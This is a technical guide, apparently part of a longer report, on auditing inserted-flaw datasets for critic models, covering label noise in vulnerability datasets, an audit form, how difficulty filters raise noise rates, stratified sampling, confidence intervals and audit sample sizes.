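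Risse and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that the 80% covers all functions, including those labelled secure, whose labels are more often right. This seems to be a misreading, because Croft and colleagues, like Risse and colleagues, checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The second is that Croft and colleagues accepted the vulnerable label for functions that merely call a vulnerable one.

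That is a real difference between the rules, but the two teams' own breakdowns suggest that they differed most over what counts as a security fix. Risse and colleagues rejected 27 of their 100 functions because the commit had not fixed a security problem. Judging by their percentages, Croft and colleagues rejected only 5 of 70 (7%) for that reason. This accounts for about 20 of the 33 percentage points between the two results. About 10 more points come from functions that a genuine fix changed only as a side effect or for unrelated reasons, a group that includes callers. The last 3 points come from functions on which Risse and colleagues reached no decision. Despite the differences between the teams, the reviewers within each team agreed with each other about equally well.

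*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a newer dataset of the same name, applied a stricter rule about context, accepting a label only if the vulnerability lay entirely within the labeled function. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, applied the same rule to 50 functions from a widely used copy of Devign and accepted 24% of them. One rejected function merely shifts some values, and an attacker could overload the program only by making it call a different function repeatedly.

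Both teams published the share of functions they rejected because the vulnerability was spread across several functions. The last column of the table adds those rejected functions back.

| Dataset | Relevant to the reported vulnerability (Croft and colleagues) | Source of the vulnerability (Risse and colleagues) | Vulnerable on its own (Ding and colleagues for Devign, Chen and colleagues for the others) | Vulnerable on its own or together with other functions |
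|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% | 42% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| DiverseVul | Not audited | 65% | 60% | 70% |

Including those functions brings the results within about five points of Risse and colleagues' results for all three datasets. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the samples contained 50 functions or fewer, and for DiverseVul the strict figure is just as close. For Devign, though, this rule appears to explain most of the difference between 24% and 47%.

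An even stricter rule would count a label as correct only if a reader could recognise the vulnerability from the function alone. Risse and colleagues checked the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable, and none met this rule. The share of correct labels in Devign is therefore 80%, 47%, 24% or zero, depending on the definition.

### An audit form

The form below covers the five parts in order. For each sampled flaw, the auditor needs the original and altered versions, the task and its documentation, any tests, and the injector's description and labels.

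1. Give an input, or a series of steps, for which the two versions produce results that a user or a calling program could tell apart. If you can explain why none exists, the verdict is *not genuine*.
2. Name the requirement that the altered version breaks on this input, and quote it if it is in writing. If there is none, the verdict is *not genuine*.
3. Does the original meet the requirement on the same input? If it doesn't, the verdict is *not genuine*. Make a note of the error in the original.
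4. Is the reference description true, and does it cover everything that the edit broke? If not, the verdict is *genuine but mislabelled*.
5. Are the location, type and severity labels right? If not, the verdict is *genuine but mislabelled*. Otherwise it is *genuine*.

If you can't answer one of the first three questions, the verdict is *undecidable*. Write down what information is missing.

The edits to the shop function would receive these verdicts:

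| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Genuine | Edit C, with the description "An order of exactly £50 now pays for shipping" |
| Not genuine | Edit A, which changes nothing, and edit B, which breaks no requirement |
| Genuine but mislabelled | Edit C, with the description "Orders above £50 now pay for shipping" |
| Undecidable | Edit A, if nobody knows whether totals can include fractions of a penny |

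The first question calls for a witness because a concrete input is easy for someone else to check. But an auditor who searches for one and fails has not shown that the edit is harmless, so a verdict of *not genuine* requires a reason, such as that both branches overwrite the changed value. Without a witness or such a reason, the verdict is *undecidable*.

Some details depend on the dataset. For a mathematical solution, the auditor would point to a false statement or an invalid step instead of an input. The team must also decide beforehand whether a redundant step counts as a flaw. Severity is a matter of degree, so auditors need examples of each level. A team that doesn't use severity labels can leave them out.

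Audits need a separate *undecidable* verdict because assigning unclear cases to another category hides them. Croft and colleagues counted ambiguous labels as correct, which made their datasets look cleaner. Risse and colleagues instead recorded "No decision" when neither reviewer could decide within 15 minutes, which happened for at most 3% of the functions in any dataset. Yadav and Wilson similarly set aside samples as "unverifiable" when the code lacked the information needed to verify them.

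Suppose an audit of 200 flaws finds 180 genuine, 8 not genuine, 8 genuine but mislabelled and 4 undecidable. The residual noise rate in the sample is 4% if all the undecidable flaws are genuine and 6% if none are, and the team should publish both figures. The mislabelled flaws don't count as noise because they are real bugs. Unlike harmless edits, they become usable once someone corrects their records.

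## Choosing which flaws to audit

The flaws to audit should come from the pool, the full set of accepted flaws, exactly as a critic will be trained or tested on it. All filtering, removal of duplicates and repair of records should happen before the draw, even if reviewers have to wait. A later filter can change the share of genuine flaws, and one that selects for difficulty will usually lower it.

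### What a difficulty filter does to the noise rate

The difficulty test that McAleese and colleagues used may have raised the share of harmless edits in their data. How much such a filter raises it depends on three numbers. Suppose that a share *p* of the candidate flaws are not genuine, and that the critic misses (says nothing about) a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the genuine ones. If the filter keeps only what the critic misses, then

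noise rate after the filter = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, with p = 3%, a = 95% and b = 30%. Of the 300 that are not genuine, 285 survive the filter, as do 2,910 of the 9,700 genuine flaws. The noise rate rises from 3% to 285 / 3,195, or about 9%, because the filter removes 70% of the genuine flaws but only 5% of the others. An audit of the candidates would give a rate of 3%, which is too low for the filtered dataset that people will use.

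A better critic increases the share of surviving flaws that are not genuine. If the critic misses only 5% of genuine flaws, that share is 37%. However, a filter that keeps half of the candidates can at most double the share that are not genuine, which happens when all of the non-genuine flaws survive.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the same effect on photographs. People have twice relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, so most of its wrong labels are known. A wrong label works like a harmless edit, because a classifier that recognises the picture correctly is still marked wrong. According to one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Among the images on which a single classifier was marked wrong, the share was 28%. Among the 1,892 on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, it was 61%, excluding a few images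 without a clear verdict. These figures imply that all 66 classifiers were marked wrong on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Two published benchmarks did not follow this pattern. In a sample from ImageNet-A, which also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, one annotator found 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that earlier models answered incorrectly, the share of disputed answers was lower than in an ordinary set. This may be because people removed unsuitable items from both benchmarks after the filter. Guo suggests using two model judges to check a random sample of the items that pass the filter, but on ImageNet-A these judges caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found, so a team would do better to use people.

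Candidates can go through many steps before the final pool, as in the research-paper benchmark of Xi and colleagues. The table gives the number of errors left after each step.

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| A model judge rejects invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| A model judge rejects errors it considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
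| A program drops errors whose original passage it can't locate | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| The inserting model searches for the error, and the team drops those it finds | 1,560 | 632 |
| The team drops altered papers that don't compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| The team keeps one error per paper, chosen at random | 448 | 265 |

The inserting model's search is the kind of filter the formula describes. It kept 53% of the remaining Gemini errors and 47% of the GPT 5 errors, so it could at most have roughly doubled the noise rate. Xi and colleagues checked only errors that had passed the filters. This was the right stage for estimating the finished benchmark's noise rate, but it means nobody knows whether the search raised that rate at all.

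The last step also matters, although it has nothing to do with difficulty, because it gives a paper with six surviving errors the same weight as a paper with one. The noise rate among the 448 Gemini errors could therefore differ from the rate among the 1,287, so an audit of the larger set would measure a slightly different mix of errors from the one critics face.

### Drawing a simple random sample

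In a simple random sample, every flaw in the pool has the same chance of selection. The team freezes the list of accepted flaws and lets a computer choose:

```python
import random
pool = sorted(accepted_ids)
sample = random.Random(4127).sample(pool, 300)
```

If the team records the list and the seed (here 4127), anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the flaws by hand. The share of sampled flaws that aren't genuine is then an unbiased estimate of the pool's noise rate.

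Financial auditors have long had rules for choosing which items to check. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on sampling in audits of company accounts, uses the term "statistical sampling" only for random selection combined with probability theory to evaluate the results. Its Irish counterpart, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling, even if the auditor tries to avoid conscious bias. It allows taking every 50th item from a random starting point, as long as the list has no pattern that matches the interval. A list of synthetic flaws can easily fail that condition. If an injector cycles through ten types of flaw in order, every 50th flaw is of the same type.

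A sampling design can also exclude some flaws unintentionally. Xi and colleagues audited Gemini and GPT 5 errors in the same 59 papers, which makes the comparison between the two models fairer. But this meant that a paper with an error from only one model could not be sampled. Only 265 papers had a GPT 5 error, so at least 183 of the 448 papers with a Gemini error were excluded. The audit could not have detected whether Gemini's errors are better or worse in those papers.

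### Dividing the pool into strata

A simple random sample of 300 might by chance contain very few flaws from a small but troublesome part of the pool. To prevent this, a team can divide the pool into strata, subgroups that it samples separately. Stratifying also lets the team report a separate figure for each subgroup, and it makes the overall estimate more precise if the items within each subgroup resemble one another (Cochran, *Sampling Techniques*, 1977).

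Strata are useful when the noise rate is likely to differ between them. Flaws can be grouped by injector, by difficulty, for the reasons above, or by type, since a deleted check and a reworded argument go wrong in different ways. Grouping them by the kind of automatic check, such as a test run or a model's judgement, is probably the most useful.

The team draws a random sample within each stratum and weights each result by the stratum's share of the pool:

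estimated noise rate = Σ (N_h / N) · r_h

Here N_h is the number of flaws in stratum *h*, N is the size of the pool, and r_h is the share of sampled flaws in that stratum that are not genuine. The automatic information that defines the strata does not have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped models' answers by their stated confidence, although the models were often badly overconfident. The estimates were still unbiased because that required only random selection within each group and correct weights. Poor strata make an estimate less precise but do not bias it.

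The team also has to divide the audits among the strata. The simplest method is proportional allocation, in which a stratum with 80% of the flaws gets 80% of the audits. Optimal allocation also takes into account how much the verdicts vary. It gives each stratum a number of audits in proportion to

N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

where p_h is the stratum's true noise rate, and the square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict. This method is also known as Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a paper by Jerzy Neyman from 1934. A stratum in which nearly every flaw is genuine needs few audits for its size, because one more verdict tells the team little.

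Suppose a pool contains 8,000 flaws backed by a failing test, with a noise rate of 2%, and 2,000 backed only by a model's judgement, with a rate of 15%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. The team can afford 300 audits. The table compares the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For a stratified sample, the standard error is

√( Σ (N_h / N)² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

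where n_h is the number of audits in the stratum. The calculation ignores a small correction for drawing from a finite pool.

| Design | Audits of tested flaws | Audits of judged flaws | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 240 | About 60 | 1.21 |
| Proportional allocation | 240 | 60 | 1.17 |
| Moderate shift | 210 | 90 | 1.08 |
| Optimal allocation | 183 | 117 | 1.06 |
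| Allocation from a bad guess | 78 | 222 | 1.36 |

A simple random sample would need about 390 audits to match the precision of the optimal design. But the optimal design requires the true noise rates, which the team is trying to estimate. In the last row, the team guesses that only 0.1% of the tested flaws are not genuine, and so audits so few of them that the result is worse than if it had ignored the strata. Moving 30 audits from the tested flaws to the judged ones gives most of the benefit with little of this risk.

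Unequal allocation also makes the weights essential. If auditors reject 4 of the 183 tested flaws and 18 of the 117 judged ones, the raw share is 22 of 300, or 7.3%. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 2.2% + 0.2 × 15.4%, or about 4.8%, so the raw share overstates the noise by about half.

Experiments with real data support a cautious approach. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 19 question-answering systems gave answers that their cited evidence supported. They compared allocating human checks proportionally with allocating them by an automatic scorer's certainty. Depending on the system, using certainty cut squared error by as much as 49.5% or raised it by as much as 71.7%. For the system with the largest rise, the scorer was almost certain about the answers in its top stratum, so the number of human checks there fell from 25 to 5,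 but people accepted only 77% of those answers. An audit that allocated checks by a model judge's certainty would have the same problem if the judge were confidently wrong about inserted flaws.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which is usually safer than giving every stratum the same number of audits. With 200 labels and strata of very different sizes, Choi and colleagues report a typical error of 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for optimal. Equal allocation can still work well in some cases. In the invented pool above, it would give a standard error of 1.08 points. In Cochran's textbook example, which estimates the population of 64 American cities, it beats proportional allocation because the few largest cities vary much more than the rest.

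The gains from stratified sampling are modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation each reduced squared error by about 9% compared with a simple random sample, and allocation based on estimated variation reduced it by about 16%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a maximum saving in human reviews of 12.9%, in a case where the model judge was much more reliable in one stratum than in the other.

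Using more strata does not always reduce the error. Liu and colleagues tried 40 strata with 100 labels, which left 30 of the strata with only two labels each, and found that 20 strata gave a smaller error. Two labels is also the minimum Cochran requires for estimating the variation within a stratum. With a few hundred audits, a team should probably use only a handful of strata.

A small pilot audit can supply the noise rates for planning. But if, say, all 30 flaws tested in a stratum turn out to be genuine, the estimated variation is zero, and the formula assigns that stratum no further audits. The team should plan with a cautious guess above zero instead. Pilot verdicts can also distort the final uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels both to set the allocation and to compute the estimate, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88%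 to 94% of the time. Some methods let a team adjust an audit as it proceeds. For example, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions to choose which labels experts review next, and its intervals remain valid whenever the audit stops. A team that doesn't want to implement such a method should fix its allocation in advance.

### Auditing only what machines cannot settle

If an automatic check can settle some cases conclusively, people need to judge only the rest. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) applied this idea to Code Defenders, a game in which some players create mutants by inserting faults into a Java program and others write tests to catch them. The aim was to find out how many of the mutants were equivalent to the original program.

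They collected 18,223 mutants of ten Java classes from five years of a university course, along with 11,261 tests that the original classes passed. They ran each class's tests on all of its mutants, and 16,595 mutants failed at least one test, so these could not be equivalent. For the remaining 1,628, they compared the compiled and optimised code with that of the original. It was identical for 434, which were therefore certainly equivalent. This left 1,193 unsettled (one mutant is missing from the published counts).

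Straubinger and colleagues judged 268 of these by hand, drawing about 20% at random from each of three strata based on the game's "equivalence duels". In a duel, a player claims that a mutant is equivalent, and its creator must either accept this or submit a test to disprove it. The strata were mutants that had survived a test in a duel, mutants that players had accepted as equivalent, and mutants that had never been in a duel. Although players often misjudged the mutants, a duel's outcome is useful for stratification as long as it is informative.

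The 434 certain cases make up 2.38% of all the mutants. From the sample, the team estimated that the unsettled group contributed another 3.36%, for a total of 5.75% after rounding. A simple random sample of 268 from all 18,223 mutants would have contained about 15 equivalent ones, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Because the 268 mutants that people judged came only from the uncertain 7% of the collection, the standard error is roughly 0.2 points, provided that their judgements were right.

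The study also shows how much the choice of pool matters. The shares below follow from the published counts and estimates.

| Pool | Mutants | Estimated share equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All mutants | 18,223 | 5.75% |
| Mutants that failed at least one test | 16,595 | 0% |
| All mutants except the 434 with identical compiled code | 17,789 | 3.4% |
| Mutants that passed every test | 1,628 | 64% |
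| Mutants that passed every test and compiled differently | 1,193 | 51% |

Keeping only the mutants that pass every test is an extreme difficulty filter. Every equivalent mutant survives it, but only about 3% of the others do. A team that used this filter to select the hardest bugs from this collection would get a dataset in which most of the "bugs" were harmless.

An audit of inserted flaws can rarely skip as much work as Straubinger and colleagues did. They only needed to know whether a mutant was equivalent. A failing test is enough to show that it isn't, but not to complete the rest of the audit form. Flaws with a failing test therefore need their own stratum and at least a small random sample. Edits that compile to identical code should be deleted from the pool before the draw.

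### Common sampling mistakes

The first 300 flaws in the file are the easiest to sample, but they may come from a few projects, one prompt or an early version of the injector, because injectors usually work through programs in some order. The Irish standard warns against selecting such blocks because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

Auditors can also save reading time by judging several flaws in the same program, but these verdicts may not be independent. For example, if nothing calls a function, every edit to it is harmless. Suppose a team draws 60 programs and audits five flaws in each. In the worst case, all five flaws in a program get the same verdict, and the 300 audits carry only as much information as 60. The true standard error is then √5, or about 2.2, times what the usual formula gives. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024)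 found a factor of about 3 for a reading test in which many questions share a passage, but only 1.1 for another test of that kind. Miller gives a formula that corrects for such groups and advises publishing the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

The team doesn't need the correction if it draws individual flaws at random from the whole pool, even if two come from the same program. Drawing one flaw from each selected program also makes the correction unnecessary, but a flaw is then less likely to be selected if its program contains many others, so the team has to weight the results to account for this.

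Some sampled flaws will be hard to judge, and an auditor may want to swap them for easier ones. Hard flaws are less likely to be genuine, so swapping them makes the pool look cleaner than it is. If 10% of flaws are hard and 30% of these are not genuine, compared with 5% of the others, the true noise rate is 7.5%, but an audit that replaces every hard flaw will give an estimate of about 5%. The British accounting standard allows a replacement only if the check doesn't apply to the selected item. If the check applies but the auditor can't carry it out, the item counts as an error. The equivalent for inserted flaws is to count every undecidable flaw as not genuine.

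Even a few skipped items can matter when the noise rate is low. Contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could decline tasks, and they declined 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. If auditors declined 4% of a sample of flaws and found 4.6% of the rest not genuine, up to 8.4% of the whole sample could be not genuine.

Teams sometimes review only the items that look suspicious, such as flaws that no critic has caught. This is a good way to find bad flaws but a poor way to estimate how common they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed the 250 of 502 questions on which an automatic grader had rejected a model's answers. They traced 143 of these (57%) to errors in the benchmark. Those 143 are only 28% of all 502 questions, though the true share of faulty questions could be somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the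 252 on which the grader had accepted an answer. A team with a list of suspicious flaws should put them in their own stratum, audit many of them, and draw a random sample from the rest.

An audit may also trace several bad flaws to a single cause, such as a faulty script. The British standard permits leaving such errors out of the estimate as one-offs only in extremely rare cases, when the auditor is highly certain that they don't represent the rest. It's better to find everything the script produced, remove it from the pool, and draw a new sample from what remains.

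## Choosing how many flaws to audit

The precision of an audit's estimate depends on how many flaws the auditors judge, and hardly at all on what share of the pool those flaws make up. Even so, teams often set the size of an audit as a percentage of the pool. Song and colleagues checked 10% of PRMBench, for example, and Straubinger and colleagues judged about 20% of their unsettled mutants.

If 5% of the flaws in a pool are not genuine, each flaw drawn at random has a 5% chance of not being genuine, whether the pool holds 10,000 flaws or a million. Many people still expect a larger pool to need a proportionally larger sample. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable sample must cover at least 10% of the population, and 16 thought this seemed right. After they had drawn samples from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000, only 3 still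 agreed.

The table compares auditing a fixed number of flaws with auditing a fixed percentage of them. It gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when 5% of the flaws are not genuine.

| Size of pool | 300 audits | 10% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.1 | ±4.1 (100 audits) |
| 10,000 | ±2.4 | ±1.3 (1,000 audits) |
| 100,000 | ±2.5 | ±0.4 (10,000 audits) |

A 10% rule gives a vague answer for a small pool and wastes a great deal of expert time on a large one.

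The pool's size matters a little because auditors never draw the same flaw twice, so a large sample leaves less of the pool unknown. The finite-population correction, which UBC's *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size* sets out, accounts for this by multiplying the margin of error by

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the size of the pool and n the number of audits. Auditing one flaw in 100 narrows the margin by only 0.5%, and auditing one in ten narrows it by about 5%. A team should apply the correction only if it wants to know about this particular pool. If it wants to predict the quality of the next batch from the same injector, the pool is itself just a sample of what the injector produces, and the correction would make the estimate look too precise.

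### Intervals that work near zero

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a proportion is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate. Halving it takes four times as many audits. The textbook 95% interval, also known as the Wald interval, puts the observed rate in place of p and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate.

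When the true rate is low, the chance that a 95% interval based on the standard error contains it can fall well below 95%. Suppose that 2% of a pool is not genuine and a team audits 100 flaws. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that all 100 are genuine. The observed rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true 2%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

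Auditing more flaws does not always make the simple 95% interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With 592, the interval for a sample with exactly one bad item ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate. The simple interval also falls short in evaluations of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average over all possible accuracies, and less often near 0% and 100%.

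The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes most of this. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate instead of the observed rate. If x of n audited flaws are not genuine, its limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z·√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The lower limit can't fall below zero, an advantage that NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, points out. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) puts the average coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true rate) at 95.3% for Wilson and 85.1% for the simple interval.

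The main alternative is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If the audit finds x bad flaws, the upper limit is the bad-flaw rate at which a sample of that size would contain x or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would contain x or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) says that people often regard it as the gold standard, but Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for most practical purposes.

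Wilson is the better default for reporting a rate. It has a weak spot very close to zero, where Brown and colleagues found that coverage can drop to about 84%, but there the lower limit is too high, so the interval errs by making the data look slightly worse than it is. The exact method suits pass-or-fail decisions, where a guarantee is worth some extra width. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both:

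```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
audit = binomtest(k=6, n=59)        # 6 of 59 not genuine
audit.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")  # 4.7% to 20.5%
audit.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")   # 3.8% to 20.8%
```

These formulas assume a simple random sample and correct verdicts. For a stratified or clustered sample, *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* replaces n with an effective sample size, the number of simple random draws that would give the same precision. Auditors' mistakes add further uncertainty.

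### What the published samples can show

The table shows all three methods applied to four small published samples. The first three samples come from FLAWS, the benchmark of errors in research papers, and the last comes from Juliet, the synthetic security dataset.

| Sample | Not genuine | Simple | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS, Gemini errors | 6 of 59 | 2.5% to 17.9% | 4.7% to 20.5% | 3.8% to 20.8% |
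| FLAWS, GPT 5 errors | 2 of 59 | −1.2% to 8.0% | 0.9% to 11.5% | 0.4% to 11.7% |
| FLAWS, Gemini errors with two annotators | 0 of 29 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.7% | 0% to 11.9% |
| Juliet | 0 of 70 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 0% to 5.1% |

Gemini's observed rate of invalid errors is three times GPT 5's, but the samples don't show that GPT 5's true rate is lower. If both models had the same true rate, the eight invalid errors would split 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 27% of the time.

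That calculation treats the samples as independent, although Xi and colleagues used the same 59 papers for both models. With paired samples, only the papers on which the two verdicts differ help distinguish the models. At most one paper can have an invalid error from both models, because one of GPT 5's two invalid errors is in the subset where all of Gemini's were valid. The differing verdicts therefore split either 6 to 2 or 5 to 1. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 in 22% of cases, so the paired comparison doesn't reliably distinguish the models either.

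When an audit finds nothing wrong, the only open question is how high the true rate could still be. A one-sided 95% limit answers it:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For the 29 Gemini errors, the limit is 9.8%, so a perfect score on that subset is compatible with nearly one error in ten being invalid, about the rate found in the full sample of 59. For the 70 Juliet functions, the limit is 4.2%. Croft and colleagues count 253,002 functions in the dataset, 37% of them labelled vulnerable, so almost 4,000 of the vulnerable labels could still be wrong.

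PRMBench's sample is much larger, at about 622 items. If 8% of them failed, the Wilson interval would run from 6.2% to 10.4%, or about 2 percentage points either way. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about whether redundant steps count as flaws.

### Estimating a rate

How many audits are enough depends on what the team wants to learn. If it wants to estimate the noise rate, it can start from a rough guess and see how wide the interval would be. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval when the observed rate equals the guess. (The first entry for 5% assumes 2.5 bad flaws, which no real audit can find.)

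| Observed rate | 50 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits | 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 5% | 1.6% to 14.9% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 20% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 15.9% to 24.9% | 17.6% to 22.6% |

Fifty audits are enough to distinguish a bad pool from a fairly good one, but not much more. If the observed rate is 2%, the true rate could be 0.4% or 10%, which would lead to very different decisions.

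To plan for a particular margin d, a team can use

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

A fixed margin can be misleading for low rates. Five points either way is decent when the rate is 20% but close to useless at 2%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* therefore argues for setting the margin relative to the rate. For a margin of half the rate, such as 10% ± 5 points or 2% ± 1 point, a team needs about 62 audits if the rate is 20%, 139 at 10%, 292 at 5%, and 753 at 2%. Pools with few bad flaws need the most audits because auditors have to read many genuine flaws to find each bad one.

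### Showing that the noise is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to show that the rate of non-genuine flaws is below a limit such as 5%, which can take far fewer audits than estimating the rate. If exactly 5% of a pool is not genuine, the chance that 59 random flaws are all genuine is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A team that audits 59 random flaws and finds that all are genuine can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

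Nuclear engineers have used the same arithmetic, under the name Wilks' formula, since the early 1990s. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 samples for this case and 299 for a limit of 1%. A limit of 2% requires 149 samples.

This plan often fails good pools, because a single bad flaw among the 59 is enough to fail. A team can allow for a few bad flaws by auditing more. All four plans below pass a pool with 5% noise at most 5% of the time, but they differ in how often they pass better pools.

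| Audits | Bad flaws allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are bad | Chance of passing if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 311 | 9 | 99.9% | 90% |

The 59-audit plan would fail a pool with 2% noise 70% of the time. It makes sense only for a team that expects almost no noise, or that can easily clean its data and try again. Otherwise, about 300 audits is a sensible number. This gives a pool with 2% noise a good chance of passing and yields a usable estimate of the noise rate.

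A team should remove or repair every bad flaw that its auditors find, even if the dataset passes the audit. The US FDA's *Sampling Plans*, written for inspectors of medical-device records, similarly allows for one or two violations in some samples but warns that no violation is "acceptable".

### Comparing two injectors

Comparing two rates takes more audits than most people expect, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two injectors, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. The number of audits for *each* injector is approximately

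n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two noise rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the 5% and the 80%.

| Noise rates | Audits per injector |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 10% and 3% | 191 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 5% and 2% | 586 |
| 4% and 3% | about 5,300 |

FLAWS had 59 audits per model. If 10% of one model's errors and 3% of the other's were not genuine, a comparison of that size would detect the difference only about a third of the time. An inconclusive result was therefore the most likely outcome even if GPT 5's errors were more often genuine.

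Auditing both injectors on the same papers or programs can reduce these numbers if convincing flaws are harder to insert in some originals than in others. In the best case for rates of 10% and 3%, the worse injector fails on every original where the better one fails, and 105 pairs are enough instead of 191. If the two injectors fail on unrelated originals, pairing saves hardly any audits, though it still saves reading time.

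Detecting a difference between 4% and 3% is rarely worth 10,600 audits. The team would do better to choose the injector by other criteria, such as how realistic its flaws are.

### Two common conventions

Many researchers take their sample size from a standard formula without considering what rate they expect. Croft and colleagues examined 70 functions per dataset and cited a 90% confidence level with a margin of 10 points. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, a study of reports wrongly labelled as bugs, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) checked 382 reports by hand for 95% confidence and a margin of 5 points.

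Both numbers come from the formula for a given margin, with p set to 50%. The product p(1 − p) is largest at that value, so the sample is big enough whatever the true rate is. For 90% confidence and a 10-point margin, 1.645 replaces 1.96, giving 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 68. For 95% confidence and a 5-point margin, the sample size is 385, which the finite-population correction reduces to 382 for the 55,522 reports in Asad and colleagues' collection.

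Assuming a 50% error rate when choosing the sample size is reasonable if the true rate could be almost anything. Croft and colleagues found between 0% and 71% of labels wrong in their four datasets, and 70 functions were enough to tell the best of these from the worst. The assumption is less suitable for inserted flaws that have already passed automatic checks, because their error rate is probably low and a margin of 5 or 10 points is too wide to be useful. If the true rate is 5%, 382 audits give a margin of about 2.2 points at 95% confidence, narrower than the 5 points calculated by assuming 50%. With 70 audits, the margin is about 5 points, as large as the rate itself.

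The convention also applies only to the sample as a whole. Asad and colleagues sampled 382 of 55,522 reports from five datasets in proportion to their size, so the share of the smallest dataset, which had 131 reports, was about one report. A team that wants a separate figure for each injector or type of flaw has to choose a sample size for each.

### Stopping early

Experts are expensive, so a team may want to look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. This is called sequential auditing. It needs its own rules because each extra look gives a bad pool another chance to pass by luck.

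Suppose a team audits 59 flaws, intending to stop if all are genuine. It finds one that isn't, so it continues to 93, where the table above allows one bad flaw. If it finds a second, it continues to 124, where the table allows two. Each of these tests alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a pool with 5% noise, but using them one after another raises that chance to about 9%.

For the same limit and confidence level, the FDA's staged plans require larger samples: 72 records with no violations, 115 with one or 157 with two. A team that moved through these stages in order would pass a pool with 5% noise only about 4% of the time. In the best case, the team would need 13 extra audits.

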